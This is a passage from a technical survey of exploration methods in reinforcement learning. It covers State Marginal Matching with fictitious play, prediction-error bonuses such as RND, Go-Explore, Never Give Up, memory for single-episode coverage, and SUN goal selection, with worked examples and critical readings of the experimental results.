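| Share of time in A, B, C, D | SMM's divergence | Reverse divergence |
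|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.22 | 2.08 |
| one third each in A, B and C, none in D | 0.29 | infinite |

SMM's objective penalises an agent only mildly for never visiting D, whereas the reverse divergence rules this out. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* defines a family of objectives with a parameter that controls this choice. As the parameter rises, the objective gives more weight to the least-explored state-action pairs.

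### A reward that changes with the policy

Lee and colleagues rewrite the SMM objective as the average of a pseudo-reward:

$$r(s)=\log p^*(s)-\log\rho_\pi(s)$$

The pseudo-reward is positive in states where the agent spends less time than the target specifies and negative where it spends more. For the agent that spends 97% of its time in A, the pseudo-reward is log(0.25/0.97) = −1.36 nats in A and log(0.25/0.01) = +3.22 nats in B, C and D. The agent receives an average of 0.97 × (−1.36) + 0.03 × 3.22 = −1.22 nats per step, which is the negative of the divergence in the table. The divergence is 1.76 bits, which equals the difference between the maximum entropy of 2 bits and this agent's entropy of 0.24 bits.

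Unlike an ordinary reward, this pseudo-reward depends on the policy. If the program froze these four values and trained the agent to maximise them, the agent could move to B, stay there and receive 3.22 nats at every step. But staying there would raise B's share to 100% and so lower its actual pseudo-reward to log 0.25 = −1.39 nats.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that in some environments no fixed reward has exactly the entropy-maximising policies as its optimal policies. For example, at a junction with a dead-end room on each side, only an agent that goes left or right with equal probability visits both rooms equally often. A fixed reward can make this behaviour optimal only by making the rooms equally valuable, but then always going left is optimal too. In general, every fixed reward has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic,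 meaning it always takes the same action in the same state.

### The game between policy and density model

To calculate the pseudo-reward, the program needs to know ρ_π, which it can't observe directly in a large environment. Lee and colleagues therefore train a density model q to approximate it. They show that the SMM objective is then equivalent to

$$\max_\pi\min_q\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\left[\log p^*(s)-\log q(s)\right]$$

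This is a two-player game. The density model learns to assign high probability to the states the policy visits, which lowers the reward there, while the policy learns to visit states to which the density model assigns low probability. The two problems are equivalent because the inner minimum is at q = ρ_π, and any other q adds D_KL(ρ_π ‖ q) to the value. The equivalence holds only if the density model is flexible enough to represent the state marginal of every policy.

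The simplest method is to update the policy and the density model in turn, each in response to the other's latest version, but this can cycle forever. Suppose an agent can spend a whole episode in either of two rooms, the target is 50% for each, and the first policy spends 90% of its time in the left room. The density model learns these shares, so the reward is log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 nats in the left room and log(0.5/0.1) = +1.61 in the right. The next policy therefore stays in the right room. The density model, refitted to this policy alone, might then assign 99% to the right room and 1% to the left. This raises the left room's reward to +3.91 nats, so the next policy stays in the left room, and the one after that returns to the right.

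Lee and colleagues instead use fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. They fit the density model to states from all past policies and train the policy to respond to the average of all past density models. The table follows the two-room example. The last column keeps the arithmetic simple by using a policy that responds to a single density model fitted to all past policies.

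| Policies so far | Latest policy | Left room's share, model fitted to latest policy | Left room's share, model fitted to all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mostly left | 90% | 90.0% |
| 2 | right | 1% | 45.0% |
| 3 | left | 99% | 63.3% |
| 4 | right | 1% | 47.5% |
| 5 | left | 99% | 58.0% |
| 6 | right | 1% | 48.3% |
| 100 | right | 1% | 49.9% |

Under fictitious play, the individual policies still switch between the rooms. But their average state distribution settles near the target, and the difference in reward between the rooms shrinks towards zero.

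With a third room, the two procedures can also produce different policies. If one policy stays in the left room, a model fitted only to that policy gives the middle and right rooms equally low probabilities. The policies that follow might alternate between the right and left rooms and never visit the middle one. A model fitted to all past policies gives both visited rooms higher probabilities, so the middle room soon has the highest reward.

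### How quickly fictitious play converges

Lee and colleagues write that fictitious play reaches an equilibrium "in finite time", which is too strong. In the two-room example, the average approaches 50% but never equals it. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies converge in the limit in any two-player game with finitely many actions where one player's gain is the other's loss.

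That convergence can also be extremely slow. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs a game with 20 actions per player in which the distance from equilibrium shrinks only as t^(−1/4), where t is the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Larger games in the same family converge even more slowly. These games refute a 1959 conjecture that the distance always shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2), which Wang had already disproved in 2025 with a single game.

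These games were designed to make convergence slow, and they differ from SMM's game, in which the density model chooses from a continuous range of distributions. SMM's connection to Hazan and colleagues' algorithm is a better guide. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that fictitious play is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm with a step size of 1/(t + 1), which gives every past policy the same weight. Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2022), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same is true for a class of problems that includes entropy maximisation, and use this result to derive a rate of convergence.

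In their code, Lee and colleagues replaced the average of the density models with the most recent one. That model still trains on states from all earlier policies, so if it fits them perfectly, every new policy is the best response and the target is uniform, the procedure is the same as Hazan and colleagues' algorithm with equal weights, except for the constant they add inside the logarithm. In practice, neither the density fit nor the best response is exact. Zahavy and colleagues place both methods in one framework and point out that Hazan and colleagues' algorithm solves a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round, while SMM only updates the policy.

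### Why the output is a mixture

In the two-room example, the hundredth policy never enters the left room. Only the collection of saved policies matches the target, so SMM returns all of them. At the start of each episode, the program picks one of them at random, and the agent follows it until the episode ends. Lee and colleagues call this the historical average policy.

The mixture matches the target across episodes, but not necessarily within one. In the example, nearly every episode stays in one room, so a user who can run only one episode would usually see only half the environment. Viteri and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which every policy that maximises state entropy moves to a random state and stays there. Such a policy never takes the one action that would reveal an unknown fact about how the environment works.

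Hazan and colleagues cite a standard result that a single randomised policy can, in principle, replace any mixture without changing the discounted state occupancy. In each state, this policy picks actions in the same proportions as the mixture does there. At a junction between two rooms, for instance, it would choose its direction at random. But building it requires estimating how often the mixture takes each action in each state, which is hard when states almost never recur.

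SMM doesn't have to save every policy during training, because it can fit the density model to stored states that each policy visited. The finished mixture does need saved policies, but Lee and colleagues found almost no difference between using five and ten of them on a robot-arm task.

On the same task, weighting all past policies equally, as the theory prescribes, worked less well than favouring recent ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that the early policies were undertrained. Fictitious play assumes that each policy is the best response to the rewards of its round, but a neural network policy may be hardly better than random early in training.

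### Dividing the target among several policies

It may be easier to train several policies that each cover part of the target than one that covers all of it. Lee and colleagues call this version of their method SM4, short for State Marginal Matching with Mixtures of Mixtures. Each component policy has a label z, and the program picks one with probability p(z) at the start of an episode. The reward for component z is

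$$r_z(s)=\log p^*(s)-\log\rho_{\pi_z}(s)+\log p(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

Here ρ_{π_z} is the state marginal of component z, and p(z | s) is the probability that component z is in control when the agent is in state s. A separate discriminator network learns to estimate this probability. The first two terms reward the component for visiting states that have a high target probability but that it has rarely visited. The third rewards it for visiting states that the other components don't.

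By Bayes' rule, the last three terms add up to −log ρ(s), where ρ is the state marginal of all the components together. So the components can match the target jointly even if none does so alone. Suppose there are two rooms and two components, each staying in a different room. The left component's reward is log 0.5 − log 1 + log 1 − log 0.5 = 0. The right component's reward is also 0, and neither would get more by moving to the other room.

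In each round, SM4 fits one density model per component, trains the discriminator, and then updates every component. It also keeps the policies from earlier rounds, so n components and m rounds produce n × m policies.

SM4 resembles earlier methods for learning distinct skills without a reward, which also train a discriminator but leave out the entropy term, −log ρ_{π_z}(s). Without that term, a component can do well by staying in one spot where no other component goes. Lee and colleagues tested both terms on a simulated point that starts where three long corridors meet. Removing either one made SM4 do worse, but removing the entropy term did more harm.

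### The argument against prediction error

Prediction-error methods such as RND explore well during training, but Lee and colleagues argue that these methods don't produce a policy that explores. They also use their theory to explain both points.

RND has the same two-sided structure as SMM. The policy maximises the predictor's error, and the predictor minimises it:

$$\max_\pi\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\left[i(s)\right]$$

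Here i(s) is RND's bonus and θ are the predictor's weights. For SMM's density model, Lee and colleagues used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. They estimated log q(s) from the VAE's squared reconstruction error. With a uniform target, the SMM agent therefore receives a bonus for states that the VAE reconstructs poorly. Both bonuses are prediction errors, but RND's network predicts random features of the state and SMM's predicts the state itself. The VAE also has a regularising term, which RND lacks.

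According to Lee and colleagues, the more important difference is that RND and similar methods respond only to the latest opponent and return only the latest policy. They give two reasons why such a policy can't be a good explorer. First, in a deterministic environment, the predictor eventually makes no errors, so the bonus is zero everywhere and no longer affects the policy. Second, even if the bonus persists, each round of training maximises a fixed reward, for which a deterministic policy is always among the best solutions. They conclude that the process can't converge to a single exploratory policy.

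The replay buffer, however, serves as the historical average. On their project page, Lee and colleagues suggest that in earlier methods the buffer matches the target distribution but the policy does not. This would explain why RND can reach distant rooms in Montezuma's Revenge even if its final policy doesn't explore.

The first part of the argument separates the methods less sharply than it seems to, because SMM's pseudo-reward is also zero everywhere when its state marginal equals the target. The methods differ if the policy then drifts away from the target. SMM's reward rises again for states the policy now visits less often. With RND, returning to a state the predictor has learned perfectly gives no bonus unless the predictor's error there has risen again.

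The second part of the argument has a gap, because a deterministic policy isn't always a poor explorer. In a 100-cell corridor with episodes of 100 steps, an agent that always walks forward visits every cell exactly once. Each new policy also maximises a fixed reward in both SMM and RND, and SMM avoids the problem only by saving its policies and mixing them. One could do the same with RND, and Lee and colleagues recommend mixing the policies that earlier methods produce during training. The argument therefore supports historical averaging more than using density models instead of prediction errors.

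RND may also retain more information from earlier observations than the argument assumes. Its predictor trains on new observations, but its weights still reflect earlier ones, so the bonus doesn't depend only on the latest policy.

Lee and colleagues compare SMM with RND conceptually but did not run RND in their experiments, so the results below don't show which of the two explores better.

### The gridworld experiment

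Lee and colleagues first tested their analysis in a small grid with two crossing hallways. In most cells, the agent's chosen action took effect only 10% of the time, and a random action replaced it otherwise. The cell at the crossing was a "noisy TV" whose randomness they could adjust. The grid was small enough that they could compute the models and policies exactly, so neural network errors couldn't affect the results.

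SMM converged to a uniform distribution over the cells, while a count-based bonus, action entropy and two prediction-error methods favoured the noisy cell. One prediction-error method used a forward dynamics model and the other used an inverse model, which predicts the action that led from one state to the next. SMM's state entropy stayed high at every noise level, whereas the inverse model's fell as the noise increased.

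Without historical averaging, SMM oscillated. The policy and the density model alternately concentrated on the left and right halves of the grid, much as in the two-room example. This supports the theory, but the good results for SMM came from the version with averaging, so they don't show that the SMM reward alone would have avoided the noisy cell.

### Moving a block with a robot arm

The main experiments used Fetch, a simulated robot arm with a gripper and a block on a table. The target was uniform over the block's positions on the table, with lower probability for states in which the block had fallen off, the gripper was far from it or the arm made large movements. Each method trained for a million steps, in episodes of at most 50. The baselines were:

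- soft actor-critic, which keeps its actions varied and was also the learning algorithm underneath SMM and the three exploration bonuses;
- a count-based bonus of −log π̂(s), where π̂(s) is the measured share of visits to a grid cell;
- pseudo-counts, computed with the same kind of VAE as SMM;
- the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), a prediction-error bonus restricted to features that the agent can affect;
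- GAIL, an imitation method that trained on artificial examples of states drawn from the target.

The exploration methods in the experiment did all receive the same external reward, which encoded the preferences about the block, gripper and arm. SMM treated this reward as the logarithm of the target distribution, while the other methods added their exploration bonuses to it.

After training, SMM's state entropy over block and gripper positions was at least as high as that of every baseline. Lee and colleagues concede that the comparison is "somewhat unfair", since SMM maximises entropy, although none of the other methods defines its own measure. They also chose each method's settings by the state entropy it achieved. The count-based baseline is nearly SMM without historical averaging, because its reward, −log π̂(s), is SMM's pseudo-reward for a uniform target, with the density estimated by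 a grid instead of a VAE.

A second test measured how useful the trained policies were by counting how many episodes each needed to move the block to a hidden goal position. SMM and SM4 had a success rate 20% higher than the next-best method's, and needed a quarter as many episodes to match ICM's performance. This test is more informative than the entropy comparison because it measures success at a task, although the goals came from the same uniform distribution over the table that SMM had trained to match.

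In an ablation, Lee and colleagues removed parts of SMM and repeated the goal test. Without historical averaging, SMM did about as well as ICM. They conclude that averaging is key, and that the choice between a VAE and a prediction error matters less. Using two or four component policies instead of one also increased success, but by less when averaging was already in use, so an agent may not need both techniques. Historical averaging also raised the state entropy of the earlier exploration methods. Much of SMM's lead over ICM therefore seems to come from averaging, which other methods could adopt, though the ablation used only four random seeds and could have missed small differences between the rewards.

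SMM stood out less from other methods when the target wasn't uniform. Lee and colleagues set a target that gave the left half of the table a higher probability than the right, and measured how closely each agent matched it. SMM and the count-based bonus did about equally well, with half the discrepancy of soft actor-critic, but no method matched the target exactly.

SMM took 44% more computing time per step than soft actor-critic. ICM took 27% more, the count-based bonus 41% more and pseudo-counts 89% more.

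### Turning a knob with a real hand

D'Claw is a three-fingered robot hand that turns a knob. Lee and colleagues used a target distribution that was uniform over all knob angles and gave lower probability to fast joint movements and unusual joint positions. They trained policies in simulation, with five training runs per method, and ran them on the physical robot. Each run was tested for 100 episodes of 50 steps, or about five seconds each. SMM turned the knob further in both directions than the baselines and completed more rotations in total.

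They tested the statistical significance of this result only against soft actor-critic. The p-values were 0.046 for the number of rotations, 0.019 for the furthest clockwise angle and 0.001 for the furthest counter-clockwise angle. All three are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but a standard correction for three tests lowers the threshold to about 0.017, and only the counter-clockwise result is below that.

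In a final experiment, Lee and colleagues trained SMM and soft actor-critic on the physical robot for 100,000 steps, which took about nine hours. SMM visited a wider range of angles than soft actor-critic, and the range grew as training continued. This shows that SMM can work without a simulator, but the experiment didn't compare it with any other exploration bonus. SMM also had to cover only a single angle, which is much easier than covering a maze or a game with many rooms.

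### Entropy without repeated measurement

SMM and Hazan and colleagues' algorithm both have to run their policies repeatedly to determine which states those policies visit. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni avoid this with EVE (EigenVector-based Exploration), which uses the environment's transition probabilities to directly compute a policy that maximises the entropy of state-action pairs.

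In a deterministic environment, the long-run share of visits to each state-action pair is the product of two numbers, u and v. These come from the eigenvectors of a matrix that combines the transition probabilities, the reward and a reference policy. Setting the reward to −log(uv) keeps it consistent with the distribution that the policy produces, so the method doesn't have to alternate between measuring visits and updating the reward. Instead, it repeatedly updates u for each pair, using the values of the pairs that can come before or after it. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni prove that these updates converge.

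The calculation penalises departures from the reference policy, so the resulting policy is still too close to it. EVE makes this result the new reference policy and repeats the calculation, and the penalty approaches zero as the two policies become the same. The output is a single randomised policy, so EVE doesn't need to store past policies.

Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni compared EVE with Hazan and colleagues' algorithm and with simpler methods that measure a policy's visits and then set the reward to −log of each state-action pair's share of those visits. They tested the methods on a small grid with a cliff that sends the agent back to the start. EVE reached a higher entropy with fewer updates. The simpler methods oscillated, as Lee and colleagues had described. To make them converge, Adamczyk and colleagues had to blend each new reward slowly into the old one and start each round from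 the previous value estimates.

EVE received the grid's transition probabilities in advance, however, so it didn't have to learn them. In an unknown environment, an agent would first have to learn a model, including which states can lead to each state. The current version also requires deterministic transitions and, according to the paper, isn't well suited to noisy-TV problems.

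## Remembering where the agent has been and going back

RND's bonus and SMM's pseudo-reward both draw the agent to rare places, but neither records how to get back to them. The route exists only in the weights of the policy network, which change throughout training. Some researchers argue that this is why agents stop exploring too early. They think an agent has to remember the places it has reached, return reliably to one of them, and only then look for something new.

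### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, trace the failures of exploration bonuses to two problems, which they call detachment and derailment.

Detachment means losing track of a promising area. Suppose an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It enters the western maze first, and the bonus leads it about halfway through. Then a few random actions take it into the eastern maze, where every cell still has a high bonus, so it explores that maze to the end. Half of the western maze remains unexplored, but the agent has already used up the bonus along the path to it. Meanwhile, the policy network has trained only on the eastern maze and has probably forgotten the western route, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting.

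Used-up bonuses alone wouldn't stop the agent from going back. If an unexplored cell 50 steps away has a bonus of 1, it is worth 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61 at the start with a discount factor of 0.99, so an agent with accurate value estimates would return to it. But the network no longer holds those estimates, and the familiar path offers no reward from which to relearn them. A replay buffer could preserve the information, but Ecoffet and colleagues expect it would need to be very large, which can make training unstable. Letting old bonuses grow back might only repeat the same process.

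SMM with historical averaging solves part of the problem by training its density model on the states visited by all earlier policies. This keeps the reward at the western frontier high, but the next policy still has to reach it.

Derailment means failing to return to a known place because of the agent's own random actions. Agents trained with an exploration bonus still need some randomness to discover new states, and they usually add it throughout the episode. If an agent acts at random on 5% of its steps, its chance of completing a 100-step route without a random action is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Reducing the rate of random actions to 1% raises this chance to 37%, but the agent hardly explores once it arrives.

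In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) doubt that a policy will learn by itself to act predictably in familiar places and randomly in new ones, though it could in principle. Their reason is that neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. The usual reward for varied actions doesn't help much, since it applies equally on the way to the frontier and beyond it.

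### Go-Explore's archive

Go-Explore addresses detachment with a permanent archive and derailment by separating the return from the exploration. It groups similar states into cells and stores a route to each cell it has found. The archive starts with only the initial state, and the program repeats these steps:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, favouring cells that look promising, for example because the agent has rarely visited them.
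2. Return to that cell without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there. In the Atari experiments, this meant up to 100 random actions, with a 95% chance of repeating the previous action so that the agent kept moving in one direction.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace a stored route if the agent has found a shorter or higher-scoring one.

In the two-maze example, the western frontier stays in the archive while the agent explores the east. Every cell in the archive has some chance of being selected, so the agent can always resume exploring from the western frontier.

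The definition of a cell matters because the archive would become unmanageable if every game image had its own cell, and the agent would have nowhere new to go if all images shared one. Ecoffet and colleagues shrank each image to a coarse grey picture and adjusted the coarseness during training so that a sample of recent images spread evenly over a suitable number of cells. In some runs they instead defined cells by hand, using the player's position, the room and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys held.

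The simplest way to return is to save the simulator's state and restore it later, which takes the agent to any archived cell instantly and without error. This method finds routes that work in the simulator, but it doesn't produce a policy that can handle randomness, so Ecoffet and colleagues then trained a policy to imitate the best routes. With the coarse images, these policies averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,954 on Pitfall!, compared with the best earlier averages of 11,618 and 0 under the same rules. With hand-defined cells, the exploration phase found all 255 rooms of Pitfall!.

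These runs used the game's score to choose between routes and to train the final policy, so their results don't measure reward-free exploration. Restoring the simulator also gave Go-Explore an advantage that RND did not have and a physical robot can't have. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore tested a version that returns using a goal-conditioned policy, a network that takes a goal and the current state as input. Such policies struggle with distant goals, so this one follows the stored route cell by cell. It averaged 20,093 points on Pitfall! and 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge. Exploring with the trained policy also found over four times as many new cells as exploring with random actions. Go-Explore therefore doesn't depend on restoring the simulator, but this version did use the hand-defined cells, which give the agent information that RND did not have.

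Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore more directly with a count-based bonus by giving both agents the same cells in a simulated robot task. The robot arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore needed for its exploration phase, the bonus agent had found only a fraction of the cells that Go-Explore found and had never put the object on the target shelf.

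All 20 runs of the bonus agent touched the object and at some point gripped it from both sides. But in 18 of them, the count for gripping was at most a tenth of the count for touching. Ecoffet and colleagues take this as evidence of derailment, meaning the agent had discovered the grip but its random actions kept it from gripping the object again. The counts can't rule out that the grip was simply hard to learn. Go-Explore restored saved simulator states in this test, so it could continue from a single lucky grip without having to repeat it.

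### A bonus that returns in every episode

*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) keeps the exploration bonus but changes how long past visits reduce it. Its agent, NGU, stores every state it visits in a memory that it clears at the start of each episode. A state the agent has already visited a thousand times is therefore rewarding again in the next episode, and so is the path to a distant frontier. Within an episode, returning to the same state soon stops producing a bonus.

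The bonus has two factors:

$$r_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{ep}}(s_t)}}\cdot\min\{\max\{\alpha_t,1\},5\}$$

Here n_ep(s_t) is an approximate count of visits to similar states in the current episode, based on the nearest neighbours in memory. The factor α_t uses RND's error to measure novelty over the agent's whole lifetime. It is 1 when the error is average and 3 when the error is two standard deviations above average. The formula never lets this factor fall below 1, so a state that is familiar over the agent's lifetime still earns the basic bonus, without the extra reward.

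NGU uses an inverse model to judge which states are similar. This model predicts the agent's actions, and representing things the agent can't affect does little to help with that. The right action now depends on where the agent has already been in the episode, so the agent also has a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the bonus without a task reward in a 21 by 21 maze. The layout changed every episode, the wall colours changed at random every step, and stepping into a wall ended the episode. NGU learned to follow each branch as far as possible before turning back, often retracing a few dozen steps to reach an unexplored part. The RND baseline learned only to avoid the walls.

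This test doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the changing colours are also a severe form of the noisy-TV problem. A version of NGU with the same episodic memory but an untrained network in place of the inverse model failed too. Its memory didn't help because it couldn't recognise places it had already visited, so moving back and forth between two positions produced a new image, and a new bonus, at every step.

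On Atari, where the agents did receive the game's score, the gain from episodic memory varied between games. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared NGU with a version of the same underlying agent whose only exploration bonus was RND's, training each for 35 billion frames. On Montezuma's Revenge, both agents averaged about 10,400 points. On Pitfall!, the RND agent scored about zero, while NGU averaged 8,400 points and explored 46 rooms per episode. NGU had to cross 14 rooms before it received its first points.

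In a simpler version of NGU with a single policy, removing the RND factor, which measures lifetime novelty, lowered the score on Montezuma's Revenge from 8,700 to 3,000. Removing it seemed to help on Pitfall!, where the score rose from 9,400 to 15,200, although results on that game varied widely. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that many rooms in Pitfall! look alike, so RND gives little reward for finding another, and that the on-screen timer creates false novelty.

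### Why covering an environment in one episode takes memory

Hazan and colleagues showed that a policy that looks only at the current state can achieve the highest possible state entropy. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, note that this result holds for an average over infinitely many episodes. They instead ask how evenly the agent covers the states within a single episode.

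Let d_h(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s during one episode h. The usual objective averages these shares over episodes and then takes the entropy, while Mutti and colleagues take the entropy of each episode and then average:

$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_h[d_h]\bigr)\quad\text{versus}\quad\mathbb{E}_h\bigl[H(d_h)\bigr]$$

The second quantity cannot exceed the first, because entropy is concave. It can be much lower if the agent visits different places in different episodes.

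For example, suppose two rooms are connected by a corridor. Each episode lasts three steps. The agent starts in the left or right room with equal chance, spends the second step in the corridor, and then chooses which room to enter.

| Choice in the corridor | Episodes that visit both rooms | Average entropy within an episode | Entropy of the average over episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right at random | 50% | 1.25 bits | 1.58 bits |
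| Always left | 50% | 1.25 bits | 1.46 bits |
| The room it did not start in | 100% | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

The random policy gets a perfect score on the usual measure, but it misses a room in half of its episodes. No other memoryless policy does better, because the corridor looks the same whichever room the agent came from. Knowing the time step wouldn't help either, since the agent is always in the corridor at the second step. To visit both rooms in every episode, the agent has to remember where it started.

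Mutti and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy with access to the full history can always achieve the best possible result within an episode. Memoryless policies do strictly worse whenever the best of them has to choose at random. This is often the case, but not always. For example, an agent can cover a straight corridor just by walking forward.

Memory makes the best policy much harder to find. With three states and ten steps, there can be up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different histories, and the number grows exponentially with episode length. Mutti and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their experiments therefore use only two three-state environments, with episodes of nine and ten steps. In both, the best policy with memory beat the best memoryless one.

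Several approximations avoid storing the whole history. A policy might remember only the last few states, keep a running summary in which older visits count for less, or use a recurrent network as NGU does. How much it needs to remember depends on the environment. In one of the two test environments, remembering the last two states was enough for a perfect result. In the other, a version of RiverSwim, forgetting any part of the episode worsened the result.

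### Choosing a goal that is both rare and within reach

An agent that can't restore a simulator needs to know which of the rare places it remembers are still within reach. Yang and colleagues designed their method SUN, short for SUccessor-to-Novelty, to answer this question. The agent learns a goal-conditioned policy, repeatedly chooses a goal from its replay buffer, and tries to go there. For each candidate goal g, it calculates the score

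$$\mathrm{SUN}(g\mid s)=\frac{V(s,g)}{n(g)}$$

Here n(g) is the number of visits to the goal g, and V(s, g) measures how easily the agent can reach g from its current state s. V is the average of γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps the agent takes to reach the goal, and attempts that never reach it count as zero. V is therefore 1 at the goal and falls towards zero with distance.

The agent learns V from its own attempts. Early in training it rarely reaches the goal it chose, so the program also relabels past attempts, treating a state the agent did reach as the goal. This technique, called hindsight experience replay, gives the agent successful examples to learn from.

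The following made-up example compares SUN's score with a simple sum of reachability and novelty, for γ = 0.99. The agent has seen the sealed room once, in an episode that started there, but can't enter it now.

| Candidate goal | Steps away | Visits n | V | Sum V + 1/n | SUN score V/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current position | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.001 | 0.001 |
| Nearby cell | 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.914 | 0.009 |
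| Distant cell | 100 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.466 | 0.037 |
| Sealed room | never | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |

SUN picks the distant cell. An agent guided only by novelty would pick the sealed room, and one guided only by reachability would stay where it is. The sum of novelty and reachability is also highest for staying put, with the sealed room a close second. Giving novelty more weight would make the sealed room's sum the highest.

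Multiplication avoids this because a goal needs both qualities to score well. An unreachable goal has V = 0, so its score is zero however rare it is. Multiplying every V by the same positive constant doesn't change which goal scores highest, so the designer doesn't have to tune a weight between the two terms. The designer still sets the balance by choosing γ. With γ = 0.99, the agent accepts up to about 69 extra steps to reach a goal with half as many visits. Changing γ changes both this trade-off and how far ahead the agent plans.

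Yang and colleagues prove that SUN's score equals the expected return from a reward of 1/n(g) for reaching the goal. This supports multiplying the two terms but not choosing 1/n in particular, because the proof works equally well for 1/√n, which has better theoretical support as a bonus in tasks with rewards.

The guarantee about unreachable goals also assumes an exact V, but the agent only has an estimate. In the two gridworlds with sealed or one-way rooms, SUN sometimes chose unreachable goals, mostly early in training, though about one-eighth as often as a version guided by novelty alone.

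### When the agent drops a goal

A goal can become unreachable while the agent is heading for it, for example if the agent falls into a trap. In a predictable environment with an accurate V, the value of the goal should rise with every step towards it. The SUN agent therefore drops a goal if its estimate of the goal's value falls below the estimate it made when it chose the goal. It then draws 256 new candidates from the buffer and picks the one with the highest score. It also picks a new goal whenever it reaches the old one.

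Yang and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. An agent that kept its goal for the whole episode did badly in the four-room grid with the trap, because it kept pursuing goals outside the room it was trapped in. An agent that reconsidered its goal at every step avoided this problem but kept switching goals, partly because each new sample of candidates might not include the previous goal. With SUN's rule, the agent changed goals often at first but, in almost all environments, hardly at all by the end of training.

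### Counting neighbours instead of visits

In continuous environments the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so SUN counts similar states instead. For each entry in the replay buffer, it stores the number of entries within a fixed radius, including the entry itself. If a new state has three neighbours, SUN sets its count to 4 and adds 1 to each neighbour's count. Because SUN updates the counts when a state enters the buffer, looking up n(g) for hundreds of candidates takes almost no computation. Unlike NGU's memory, these counts last for the whole of training.

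The program first rescales each dimension so that the same radius can be used for all of them. The radius still has to grow with the number of dimensions, because halving it shrinks the neighbourhood's volume by a factor of 4 in two dimensions and 256 in eight. If the radius is too small, nearly every state has a count of one and the score depends only on reachability. Yang and colleagues used a radius of 0.25 in most environments and 0.5 in the eight-dimensional moon-landing task.

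### SUN against two other ways of choosing goals

SUN's main competitors measure novelty by disagreement. They train several estimates of V, and treat a goal as uncertain if the estimates differ. AdaGoal, from *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (2021), aims for goals of intermediate difficulty. In small environments, it provably needs close to the fewest samples that any algorithm could manage. *DISCOVER* (2025) is designed for an agent that eventually has to reach a particular target g*. At the start of each episode, it selects the goal that maximises

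$$\alpha\,[V(s_0,g)+\beta\sigma(s_0,g)]+(1-\alpha)\,[V(g,g^*)+\beta\sigma(g,g^*)]$$

where s₀ is the starting state and σ measures the disagreement. The first bracket favours goals that are achievable and uncertain, and the second favours goals that may lead to the target.

Yang and colleagues tested simplified forms of both methods. They used only the first bracket of DISCOVER because there was no target to reach. For AdaGoal, they used the neural network version, which picks the goal with the greatest disagreement, without the distance limit used in the version for small environments.

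They ran every method with 20 random seeds in each of 13 environments, including gridworlds, mazes, a robot arm and standard control tasks. The table gives the pooled results. Entropy is scaled so that 1 means perfectly even visits.

| Method | Coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.860 | 0.891 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 0.851 |
| DISCOVER | 0.742 | 0.827 |
| Random actions | 0.402 | 0.705 |

These figures are averages over the whole of training, so a method scores higher by exploring quickly as well as broadly, and SUN's 0.860 does not mean it ended with 86% coverage. The figures also leave out the best quarter and the worst quarter of the runs. Within the same environment, a SUN run had higher coverage than an AdaGoal run 88% of the time and a DISCOVER run 85% of the time.

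The goals the agents chose in MountainCar help explain the ranking. DISCOVER mostly chose goals near the starting position, while AdaGoal chose distant ones before the agent could reach them. SUN's goals moved outwards gradually. However, DISCOVER's results might improve with a different β, since Yang and colleagues tuned only the radius for SUN's counts.

Tests of SUN's individual parts suggest that both the score and the rule for dropping goals contribute to coverage. Coverage was 0.825 when the agent kept its goal for the whole episode and 0.835 when it reconsidered at every step. A version that added novelty to reachability reached a pooled coverage of 0.841, but in the harder of two mazes for a four-legged robot it averaged only 0.091, compared with 0.323 for the standard version.

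### Full coverage with uneven visits

In the three gridworlds, coverage averaged at least 0.99 for every method, so only entropy distinguished them. In the maze with a narrow passage near the start, entropy was 0.988 for SUN, 0.973 for AdaGoal, 0.954 for DISCOVER and 0.910 for random actions. Goal selection helped far less in the grid with three sealed rooms, where random actions had an entropy of 0.942, almost the same as SUN's 0.944 and higher than DISCOVER's or AdaGoal's. AdaGoal had the lowest entropy there, 0.901, because it often chose goals in rooms that the agent couldn't enter.

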